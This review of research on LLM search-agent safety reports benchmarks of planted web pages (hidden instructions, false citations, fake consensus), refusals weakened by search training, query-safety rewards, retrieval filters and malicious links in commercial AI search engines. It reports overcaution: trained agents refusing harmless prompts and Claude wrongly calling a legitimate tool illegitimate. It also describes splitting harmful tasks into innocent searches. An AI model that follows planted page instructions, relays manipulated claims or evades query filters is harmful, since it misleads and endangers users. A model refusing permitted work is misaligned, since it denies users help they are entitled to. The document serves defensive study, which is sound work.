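The most direct evidence on false and manipulative pages comes from SafeSearch, a set of tests that Dong and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. (A separate training method for search queries has the same name.) The tests use 300 harmless questions, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, biased claims, harmful advice, hidden instructions and misinformation.

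The language model o4-mini generated a realistic question, a bad outcome (such as recommending a certain product regardless of its quality), guidelines for a web page that might cause this outcome, and a checklist for recognising it. A second model wrote the page and gave it a current date. The researchers added this page after five real Google results and checked whether the answer showed the bad outcome, running every case three times. Without the planted page, the bad outcome appeared in only 0.81% of answers on average, so the page caused nearly all the failures. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and on a sample of 200 its verdicts matched those of two human judges 96% and 98% of the time.

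The researchers kept only cases in which the planted page had fooled Qwen3-8B. For hidden instructions, 6.8% of the generated cases passed this filter and the other checks. The success rates therefore apply to pages that had already worked on one model and are much higher than the rates for an arbitrary bad page. Comparisons between other models are more reliable.

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three designs. In the fixed design, the system searches once for the user's exact words and hands the results to the model. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and may do so up to three times. The deep-research design splits the question into parts, searches for each, and considers whether it needs another round. These are some of the attack success rates, in percent:

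| Model | Fixed search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |
| o4-mini | 60.2 | 43.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 5.0 | not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6% with tool calling. Small differences mean little, because GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling had rates of 66.6% and 74.6% in other experiments in the paper. The ranking of the designs also depends on the model. Deep research was the safest design for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5-mini did better with tool calling.

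Misinformation was the hardest risk to defend against. Under fixed search it succeeded in 72.9% of cases on average, compared with 55.3% for hidden instructions. Under deep research the figures were 57.1% and 10.5%. GPT-5 with tool calling never followed a hidden instruction. A model can learn to recognise a command in the middle of a web page because it is out of place. A false claim is harder to recognise because it looks like any other claim, and the model may have nothing to compare it with. For example, one test question asks for evidence that a new migraine medicine called Neurozap causes liver damage. The planted page may well be the only search result that mentions such a product, in which case the model should say that the claim has no independent support.

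Users would find it hard to notice these failures. In the tests with tool calling, a language model rated how helpful the answers seemed. The average score was 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

More searching helped most when the system forced it. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini different numbers of searches and recorded these attack success rates:

| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
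|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, model may stop early | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Tool calling, all searches forced | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, system may stop early | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, all searches forced | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

When the system could stop early, a larger search allowance made no difference to tool calling and only a modest one to deep research. When the system had to use all its searches, tool calling was safer than deep research, so the earlier advantage of deep research seems to come from using more of its searches. However, the test favored systems that kept searching, because the planted page appeared only in the first search and every later search added more real pages. When the researchers moved the planted page from the first to the third of three forced searches, the attack succeeded more often. An attacker who also published pages for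 the likely follow-up searches could remove much of the benefit of searching more.

### The knowledge-action gap

Dong and colleagues also tested two simple defences in the fixed design. Warning the model in the prompt that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini first remove search results it classified as unreliable cut attack success roughly in half. This filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages. Most of these were easy to spot because their authors had not tried to disguise them, so the filter would probably catch fewer pages from a careful attacker.

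GPT-4.1-mini thus recognised many of the pages that misled it when it was answering questions. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap: a model can identify a bad source when someone asks it to, yet still rely on that source during another task. The figures give a rough idea of the size of the gap. The planted page misled GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5% of cases. If it would have missed the page in 55.8% of cases even when asked, then in at least

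90.5 − 55.8 = 34.7%

of all cases it was misled by a page that it could recognise as bad. The figure cannot be higher than the recall, 44.2%. This assumes that the recall was about the same for this set of cases. Closing the gap completely would therefore still leave GPT-4.1-mini misled about half the time, because it did not recognise the other pages as bad at all.

The gap also appears in a much safer model. GPT-4.1-mini read summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 runs under fixed search. In 645 runs, the reasoning included a warning about the planted page, but the attack still succeeded in 123 of them (19%). The success rate was no higher in the runs without a warning (14%). Discussion of source credibility was a better sign of a safe answer, as attacks succeeded in 15% of the runs whose summaries included it and 35% of the others.

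Dong and colleagues put more weight on the finding that attacks succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs in which GPT-5-mini did not reflect on the search results. This figure looks like a misprint, because it implies 274 successful attacks in total, while the other two breakdowns of the same runs give 150. Swapping the numbers of successes and failures restores the total of 150 and lowers the success rate without reflection to 15%, slightly below the rate with it. The evidence that reflection protects GPT-5-mini is therefore weak. More reasoning did not clearly make GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash safer either.

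### SearchGEO

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They built SearchGEO, which measures whether planted pages can make a search agent recommend a particular product or service. It has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers ran each question once with clean results and six times with different attacks, for a total of 308 runs per model, including 264 attacks. The planted pages replaced the first result or the first three of ten, and could appear again when the model searched for something closely related.

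Three of the attacks hid text in a page or put a misleading summary in the search results. They hardly ever worked, with average success rates between 0.3% and 2.4%. The other three tampered with the apparent evidence. One used a page that seemed to come from an institution, another used several seemingly independent pages that agreed, and the last used pages that cited one another. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

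| Model | All six attacks | False institution | False agreement | False citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
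| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |

The overall figures look reassuring because half of the attacks were kinds that barely worked, but false citations succeeded 37.2% of the time on average. If the 264 attacks were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/264, or 1.1%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attacks reuse the same 44 questions.

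Like SafeSearch, SearchGEO found that models resist hidden commands better than false evidence. In Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions worked in 2.3% of cases, while factual claims hidden in the same places worked in 18.2%. The two papers' success rates are not comparable, because SafeSearch selected pages that had already fooled a model, while SearchGEO tested a narrower aim with more prominent pages. SearchGEO's lower rates therefore do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. All the models SearchGEO tested date from before June 2026, and companies have released newer ones since.

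Of the attacks with false citations that failed by this measure, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim without producing an outright recommendation. On the consumer technology questions, models also overrated their own manipulated answers. They gave these answers an average credibility of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a separate model that had no information about the attack gave them 0.30.

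Chen and colleagues got better results than SafeSearch with a more detailed warning. They told three models to examine sources, compare them and watch for signs of manipulation. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Running the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source assistant framework, helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 but made Gemini 3 Flash 31.8 points more vulnerable to the false institution. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested with one model will work with another.

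Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another either. Chen and colleagues asked the two safest models about "skills", add-ons that users can install to let an AI assistant do more. In 18 cases with false agreement between pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the fabricated skill, but GPT-5.4-mini did so 17 times and the larger GPT-5.5 did so 16 times. However, when Claude was asked ten questions about OpenClaw and given clean search results, it answered none of them usefully, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or the relevant kind of skill was legitimate. It made no such mistake in small tests with other tools.

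### Where the improvement comes from

General capability, safety training and more searching could each explain why newer models are harder to mislead. If general capability is the cause, developers can expect the problem to shrink as models become more capable. If safety training is the cause, robustness depends on which companies do it and which attacks they train against.

Searching more can make a given model safer, as the forced searches showed for GPT-4.1-mini, but it cannot explain the largest differences between models. Under fixed search in SafeSearch, every model received the results of a single search, yet GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 18.4%. In SearchGEO, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 4.9 searches per question on average and was misled more often than GPT-5.4-mini, which made 1.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2.3.

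Capability explains some of the difference between models. Within the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, the larger model in SearchGEO was always safer than the smaller one. This pattern does not hold across families, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, was misled more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap one. In SafeSearch, two versions of Qwen3-235B with the same number of parameters failed in 78.7% and 43.3% of cases under fixed search. Differences in training must be responsible, but the results do not show which part of the training mattered.

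Safety training remains a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolated its effect. Dong and colleagues suspect that GPT-5-mini benefits from deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI trains models to reason about safety rules before answering. They had no access to the model's full reasoning and call their findings exploratory. Chen and colleagues observed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged search results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources, while the GPT models seemed to rely more on prior knowledge. This reliance protects a model from planted pages but also makes it less likely to accept genuine corrections.

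For a proper comparison, researchers would train two copies of the same base model for general ability and give one of them additional safety training on unreliable sources. They would then show both copies the same documents after the same number of searches, so any difference between them would be due to the safety training. Repeating the test with more searches would show how much searching helps each copy. Only a company or a group with an open model and a large budget could do this, because developers of commercial models rarely release versions that differ in just one respect.

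The test would also need pages that are surprising and true. In both SafeSearch and SearchGEO, a model that distrusted every new claim would get an almost perfect attack score. A fairer measure is

share of sound claims accepted − share of false claims accepted,

which is zero for a model that believes everything and for one that believes nothing. The ten OpenClaw questions allow a rough calculation. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers to all ten with clean results and recommended the fabricated skill in all ten under attack, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers in the first case and no bad recommendations in the second, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. On those questions neither of the two safest models in SearchGEO was weighing the evidence.

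## The view that unsafe searches should be stopped at the query

Some researchers want to stop harmful searches before they happen, because good judgement about sources doesn't help when the request itself is harmful. If a user asks how to make a poison, a more accurate source makes the answer more dangerous.

The main argument for stopping unsafe searches at the query is that a model tends to use pages once it has retrieved them. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong even when the model searches for a harmless reason. (Its training method shares only its name with the tests by Dong and colleagues.) A model asked how to kidnap someone might look up recent cases to explain the legal consequences, find accounts of how the criminals did it, and summarise those. Stopping the query would keep the accounts out of the model's input.

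A query is also quick to check because it is usually one line long, while Ou and colleagues admitted that screening every page thoroughly would delay the answer. If the search is blocked, it can't produce a harmful citation.

### How training for search can weaken refusals

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to search. The model attempts a question, writing its reasoning, one or more queries and an answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one and assigns a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

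In one common method, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of five attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.4, so the correct attempts score 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below. Training makes everything the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely, including the queries. It skips the retrieved text, which the model didn't write.

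The full objective has a second term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ πref )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for attempt y at question x, π is the model in training and πref is the version it started from. The KL term measures how much the two models differ, and β sets the weight of that term. Both the reward and KL terms are averages over the training questions. If those questions are all harmless, neither term directly measures how the model's refusals change.

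In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on factual questions. According to a revised version of the paper, a correct, properly formatted answer earned a reward of 1.0. A wrong one earned 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the right answer and 0.2 if they didn't, so a query that found the right answer added 0.1 even when the model answered wrongly. No reward depended on whether a query was harmful.

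The researchers then gave the models 299 harmful requests. A language model rated the results on three scales from 1 to 5:

| Scale | 1 means | 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Full answer without warnings | Complete refusal |
| Answer safety | Extremely harmful content | No harmful content |
| Search safety, for each query | The search will return information on how to do harm | The search will not return such information |

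These ratings correlated closely with human ones on a sample of 50 responses (0.82 to 0.88). The researchers converted them to a scale from 0 to 100.

Under normal conditions, training for search did not reduce refusals. Qwen's refusal score was 91.8 before training and 92.5 after, and Llama's was 96.2 before and 97.1 after. Qwen often declined the request and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. The queries were less safe, scoring 72.3 for Qwen and 41.3 for Llama, although Llama searched the local corpus only 23 times across all 299 requests.

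The refusals were fragile because they depended on the model declining before it searched. When it searched first, its query usually repeated the harmful request, and more harmful searches and a harmful answer often followed. Yang, Padarha and colleagues also tested larger Qwen models:

| Model | Answer safety: normal | Search first | Repeated searches first | Search safety: normal | Search first |
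|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 41.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.5 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 72.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 74.3 | 57.8 | 22.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 97.8 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 31.5 |

The largest model held up best, but its answers also became less safe. The paper's summary gives a drop in answer safety of up to 82.5%, which sounds worse than these scores. The percentage measures how far a model fell towards a version that had learned to search without first learning to follow instructions and refuse. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that version scored 42.7, so the drop is

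(89.5 − 50.9) / (89.5 − 42.7) = 82.5%.

Measured against its own starting score, the model lost 43%.

Training for search also can't be the only cause. In the revised version, Qwen-2.5-7B scored only about 37 for search safety when it searched first, even before reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training had taught it to refuse, but not to search safely. Yang, Padarha and colleagues also found that the pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished harmful from harmless queries was almost unrelated to the pattern for refusal. Strengthening the query pattern raised the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267. If the two patterns are separate, a developer can't assume a model that refuses reliably will also write safe queries.

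The researchers used this pattern to build a remedy. During training they subtract a penalty from the reward:

r = rtask − λ max(0, h · d)

Here rtask is the reward for a correct answer, h is the model's internal state as it begins a query, d is the direction associated with harmful queries, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The method needs no harmful training questions and adds 0.3% to the computation in each step. According to the paper, it restores safety to the level before search training, but that level was low. When the models searched first, Qwen's search safety was 39.7 with the penalty, compared with 37.0 before search training, and Llama's was 24.8, compared with 22.5. The penalty seems to prevent further damage without repairing the original weakness. The researchers have not tested it against an attacker who designs requests to get around it.

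### A reward for each query

Zhan and colleagues made safety part of the reward. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a mix of 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful requests. On factual questions, the models earned a reward for the correct answer. For harmful requests, a language model judged whether the final answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and harmless answer). It also judged each search query.

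Leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward for a harmful request is

R = λs [ F + λq Σt η^(t−1) v(qt) ].

F is the final answer's score, which equals its helpfulness rating if the answer is safe and −1.5 if it is unsafe. v(qt) is +1 if query t is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. The factor η = 0.9 makes later queries count slightly less, and the sum covers at most three queries. The weights are λs = 0.5 for the whole reward and λq = 0.01 for the queries.

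Suppose that a user asks for an email that will trick people into revealing their bank details. The agent first searches for examples of such emails, which the judge marks as unsafe. It then searches for ways to recognise them, which is safe, and gives the user advice on recognising them. The judge rates this answer as safe, with a helpfulness of 2. The queries contribute −3.5 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.6, so the reward is

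R = 0.5 × [ 2 + 0.01 × (−2.6) ] = 0.987.

If both queries had been safe, the reward would have been 0.5 × [2 + 0.01 × 1.9] = 1.0095. If the agent had written the fraudulent email after the original two queries, it would have received 0.5 × [−1.5 − 0.026] = −0.763.

The unsafe query therefore lowered the reward by only 0.0225, while each additional point of helpfulness adds 0.5. Such a small penalty might still matter, partly because it is applied at the end of the query, whereas the reward for the answer arrives at the end of the whole attempt. Zhan and colleagues tried several values of λq, and each positive value gave safer and more helpful answers than zero.

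### What the query reward adds

The researchers tested the agents on three sets of harmful requests. Two of them, RRB and StrongREJECT, contain mostly plain requests, and WildTeaming disguises them with role play and similar devices. These are the percentages of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model:

| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
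| Search agent before training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| Agent trained for correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Same agent, with unsafe queries blocked | 30.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 |
| Reward for safe final answers only | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Access to search made the model more harmful, and rewarding it only for correct answers made it even more so. However, Qwen-2.5-14B gave harmful answers to fewer of the StrongREJECT requests as a search agent (7.9%) than without search (8.8%).

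Zhan and colleagues report that SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 70%. Compared with the agent trained only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model gave 79%, 91% and 82% fewer harmful answers. For the smaller model, the reductions were 72% and 76% on the plain requests but only 45% on WildTeaming. SafeSearch did not make question answering worse. The larger SafeSearch agent got 54.9% of TriviaQA questions right, the same as the agent trained only for correct answers, and did slightly better on two other sets.

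A revised version of the paper reports a larger reduction of more than 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the same language model judged the answers in both training and testing, so the agent may have partly learned to get good ratings from that model. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers instead, the reductions were 79% to 85%. These lower figures are more credible because Claude agreed with human safety judgements on 94.3% of a sample of 192 answers, compared with 89.1% for the original judge.

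Most of the improvement came from rewarding the final answer. Adding the query reward lowered the harmful rate by a further 3.5, 6.2 and 8.2 percentage points on the three sets, or 11% to 19% of the total reduction. An agent rewarded only for safe final answers was the least harmful, but it refused more often, and its safe answers to RRB requests had an average helpfulness of 2.04, compared with 2.76 for SafeSearch. The query reward therefore mainly helps an agent to be fairly safe without becoming much less helpful.

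The query reward also made the agent search less. The agent searched in response to 27.9% of StrongREJECT requests without the reward and 4.9% with it. Much of the reward's effect may therefore come from the agent not searching at all, rather than from writing better queries.

Blocking unsafe queries is the most direct test of the view, and it lowered the rate of harmful answers on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%. Zhan and colleagues had found that harmful answers were most common after unsafe queries, with a correlation of 0.75, but this doesn't prove that the queries caused the harm. A request that leads a model to write an unsafe query probably also leads it to write a harmful answer. Retrieved documents do seem to make harmful answers more likely, since a version that always searched for the user's exact words gave harmful answers to 44.3% of RRB requests. But the small effect of blocking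 suggests that developers also have to train the model that writes the answer.

All this evidence comes from small models released in 2024. The SafeSearch agents could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less dangerous material than the open web. Commercial search systems may also have safeguards that neither group tested.

### Typing errors and rewording

Queries can also fail by accident. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of questions while trying to keep their meaning. They used GPT-4o to make questions more formal, to make them less clear or to add redundant information. In the less clear version, for example, the question of when the Cannes film festival takes place became "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" They also used a program to add typing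 errors to 10% or 25% of the words.

The researchers measured recall, the share of relevant passages that appeared among the first five results. They compared BGE, which searches by similarity of meaning, with BM25, which matches words, among other methods. The scores are percentages:

| Questions and search method | Original | Redundant | Formal | Unclear | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
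| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Formal wording did little damage. On Natural Questions, typing errors in a quarter of the words cut both methods' recall by about half. Redundant information did the most damage to BM25 on the biomedical questions, probably because the extra words matched irrelevant articles. This matters for health searches because people often describe their whole situation before asking a question.

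The model that writes the answer cannot easily make up for a failed search. Three models mostly recovered from the milder typing errors when Perçin and colleagues gave them the right passages directly. In the complete system, accuracy on Natural Questions largely followed the quality of retrieval. On BioASQ, unclear and redundant questions also led to errors even when the models had the right passages, so improving the search would solve only part of the problem.

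The obvious safeguard is query rewriting, in which a model or another program corrects the user's words, removes irrelevant details or adds useful terms before the search. On Natural Questions, a rewriter that restored the original wording of queries with typing errors in 10% of their words would recover nearly 15 points of recall with BGE. Perçin and colleagues, who did not test any such methods, say that they can improve performance but take extra computing. They recommend that developers first find out which part of their system is sensitive to which changes, and then rewrite queries only where it helps.

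Search agents already write their own queries and probably correct many ordinary typing errors, but a rewriter may also change a query's meaning. If the 62-year-old woman asks whether she should start taking aspirin and the system searches for "benefits of daily aspirin", the query omits her age and the fact that she is asking about starting aspirin rather than continuing it. Spelling correction has similar problems with specialised terms. Perçin and colleagues note that spelling checkers often flag "agentic" as an error. Unfamiliar drug names could be flagged too.

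### When a safe query is not enough

A harmless query can return bad pages, as Dong and colleagues showed with planted pages. Harmless pages can also make a model more willing to help with a harmful request. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that even pages with warnings or safety advice increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The researchers call this the Safe Source Paradox. Pages that warn about a danger are still relevant to it, and search is useful because it returns relevant pages. An agent that turns a dangerous query into a search for safety advice may therefore still give a harmful answer. Harmful compliance remained elevated after the researchers tried several defences in the retrieval process.

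Checking queries one at a time can also miss a harmful task, because an agent may divide it into searches that look innocent separately and then combine the results. *COMPASS* (2026) makes this objection to SafeSearch, whose rewards cover queries and final answers but not the other steps. *COMPASS* instead proposes exploring many possible sequences of actions during training to find risky steps in between.

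A stricter filter would catch more of these searches but would also block legitimate ones. A nurse, a worried parent and someone planning self-harm could all search for the dose at which aspirin becomes dangerous. In SafeSearch, the judge receives only the query, not the user's question or any information about who is asking, and is told to mark a query as unsafe when in doubt.

If unsafe searches are rare, even a fairly accurate filter would block more harmless searches than unsafe ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 queries are unsafe and that the filter classifies 89% of both kinds correctly, which is about the accuracy of the SafeSearch judge on answers. It would block 89 unsafe queries and 1,089 harmless ones, so 92% of the blocked queries would be harmless. The true figure depends on the users and on how strictly the developer sets the filter.

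Training can reduce refusals of harmless requests but hasn't eliminated them. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look risky. The agent trained only for correct answers refused 1.0% of them, SafeSearch refused 12.1%, and SafeSearch without the reward for helpfulness refused 27.3%. Some refusals still included useful alternatives. When a user wanted harmless compounds that would look like a dangerous reaction in a video, the agent declined but offered safe ways to get a similar effect.

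Medical questions could also be affected, because the judge's instructions for final answers list specialised medical advice as unsafe content. An agent trained with this judge might become reluctant to tell the 62-year-old woman what the aspirin trials found. Her query is harmless and should pass the filter, but a query that retrieves the 2016 statement would pass too.

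## The view that bad sources should be kept out

A harmless query can return the 2016 aspirin statement only if that statement is in the collection the system searches. Some researchers would therefore put the main safeguard at the retrieval stage, removing bad documents before the model reads them.

A document that the model never reads cannot mislead it, whatever the model's weaknesses. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of 152 papers, describe two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must mislead the model once it is there. In symbols,

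P(attack succeeds) = P(page is retrieved) × P(model is misled | page is retrieved).

Training the model lowers the last factor, while keeping pages out lowers the one before it, which a developer can do without changing the model. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a filter that removed 80% of the planted pages would have cut GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate from 90.5% to 18.1%, about the same as GPT-5's without a filter. This assumes that the pages the filter misses are no more persuasive than those it removes, which is optimistic if attackers know about the filter.

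Search companies also have more information about a site than a model that has read only one of its pages. They have fought spam for over two decades, and they hold data on a site's age, links and past conduct.

Ordinary relevance ranking does not keep bad sources out. Attackers write planted text to match the question, so it tends to rank near the top. Excluding bad sources requires some other signal, and each available signal has a weakness.

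### Admission and provenance

The earliest safeguard controls what enters the corpus, and it relies on someone approving the documents. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common arrangement for large services, in which one organisation maintains the documents and the search index together in the cloud. A hospital with such a system can have an editor approve every guideline before it is added.

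Large collections need automatic checks as well. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a method called SeCon-RAG filters the database by meaning and by how documents cluster together. Another approach removes commands written in invisible text from web pages before the pages enter the system, but it leaves false claims in the visible text.

Approval fails when the editor is mistaken or too busy. It also goes out of date, as a hospital's approval of the 2016 aspirin statement would have in 2022. Documents can change after approval, too. Palanisamy and colleagues warn of tampering with indexes stored on phones and other local devices, which are monitored less.

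Provenance is a record of where a text came from and who changed it. When an editor adds a document, the system can store its source, its date, the editor's name and a hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone alters even one letter, the code no longer matches. The record can also show that one document replaces another, which makes provenance one of the few safeguards that can catch the old aspirin advice. If the entry for the 2022 statement lists the 2016 one as its predecessor, the system can leave out the 2016 statement automatically.

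However, provenance shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. A perfect record of the fake bixonimania studies would have correctly shown that they came from a preprint server. Provenance is also lost when someone restates a text. A blog that repeats the 2016 advice in its own words has a new author and a new date, and nothing connects it to the statement that the Task Force replaced. Most web pages have no provenance record at all.

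### Site reputation

On the open web, reputation has to do the work of approval. Google's original ranking method treated a link as a kind of vote, which counted for more if it came from a page that itself had many good links. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes a similar idea for language models in RAGRank, which adds the authority of the source to the retrieval score. In the simplest version, a weight w sets how much authority counts:

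score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × authority.

Here is an invented example for the aspirin question, with w = 0.3:

| Page | Relevance | Authority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 |
| Sound page from a new, unknown clinic | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.660 |
| Task Force statement, 2022 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| Task Force statement, 2016 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.830 |

If pages were ranked by relevance alone, the planted page would come first. Adding authority to the ranking puts both Task Force statements above the planted page, but the unknown clinic still ranks below it. Authority also can't distinguish the current Task Force statement from the outdated one. Attackers can gain a reputation too, by setting up sites that link to each other, buying a domain with a good history, or posting on a respected site that accepts contributions from anyone.

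### Filtering and re-ranking the candidates

A search usually returns more documents than the model will read, so the system can first compare them, for example by checking whether they agree. GRADA, another method in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, builds a graph of how similar the retrieved documents are to each other. If a planted passage closely resembles the question but has little in common with the other documents, GRADA moves it down the list, ideally far enough that the model won't read it. An attacker can respond by planting several pages that support each other. The method could also push down correct new information, such as the Task Force's 2022 statement on the day it came out.

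Fluency is a second signal. Text that an attacker has optimised by computer to match a query often contains odd strings of words, and a language model can measure this as perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σi log p(wi | w1, ..., wi−1) ).

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each word given the ones before it. Improbable text has high perplexity, which the filter RAGGuard uses as one of its warning signs. A related method, GMTP, finds the words that contribute most to a passage's match with the question, hides them, and has a language model predict them. If the predictions are poor, somebody may have inserted the words to manipulate the search results. Neither test is of much use against a false page in ordinary English, which any current language model can write.

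Other filters look for passages that influence the answer too much. Choudhary and co-authors remove passages with abnormal attention weights, internal values that indicate how much the model draws on each passage. But if only one passage contains the correct answer, it should have a strong influence, so these filters work best when several good documents each contain the answer.

These methods still make an attack harder. According to the survey, the most effective planted texts are often unnatural, so attackers have to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection.

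### Seven AI search engines

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malicious material gets through in seven commercial products: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Microsoft's Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi.

The researchers started with 24,037 web addresses that three security databases, PhishTank, ThreatBook and LevelBlue, had listed as malicious. They kept only sites that were still online and had valid certificates, and discarded link shorteners, cloud storage and domains for sale. After checking the rest by hand, they had 325 sites and drew a random sample of 100. The sites' subjects included popular software, streaming services and cryptocurrency exchanges. GPT-4o condensed each site's title and headings into five keywords, then turned them into an ordinary question, such as how to use the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet.

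Malicious sites disappear quickly, so the researchers finished the tests within five days of collecting the data. An annotator labelled every link in the answers using detection services, and others reviewed the doubtful ones. If three annotators could not settle a link, the researchers counted it as harmless.

The labels depend on how a malicious link appears. Main risk means the answer cites the link without warning, so the user is one click away from harm. Warning risk means the answer cites it but warns the user or suggests a legitimate site. Source risk means the link appears only in the longer list of pages that the engine consulted.

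Across the seven engines, 47% of answers contained a malicious link, and 34% cited harmful content in the answer itself. For keyword queries, Grok had the most main-risk answers, 41 out of 100, followed by TextCortex with 34 and Kimi with 32. ChatGPT Search cited malicious pages in 21 answers, with or without a warning, and listed them only among its sources in another 40.

The engines differed most in what they did with malicious pages after finding them. ChatGPT Search found 3.04 per keyword query, more than most of its competitors, but cited only 13.2% of them. Perplexity Pro cited 70.7% and Doubao 67.6%, though Doubao attached a warning to most of those it cited. Some form of screening between retrieval and citation therefore seems effective, although the results don't show how ChatGPT Search did it.

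The wording of the query also mattered. When Luo and colleagues used ordinary questions instead of keywords, the number of ChatGPT Search answers free of malicious links rose from 39 to 60. Most other engines also improved, but Doubao and Kimi got worse. Entering a web address directly was riskier. Of 49 accessible malicious links that Grok had previously listed only as sources, 48 then appeared in the answer itself, with or without a warning.

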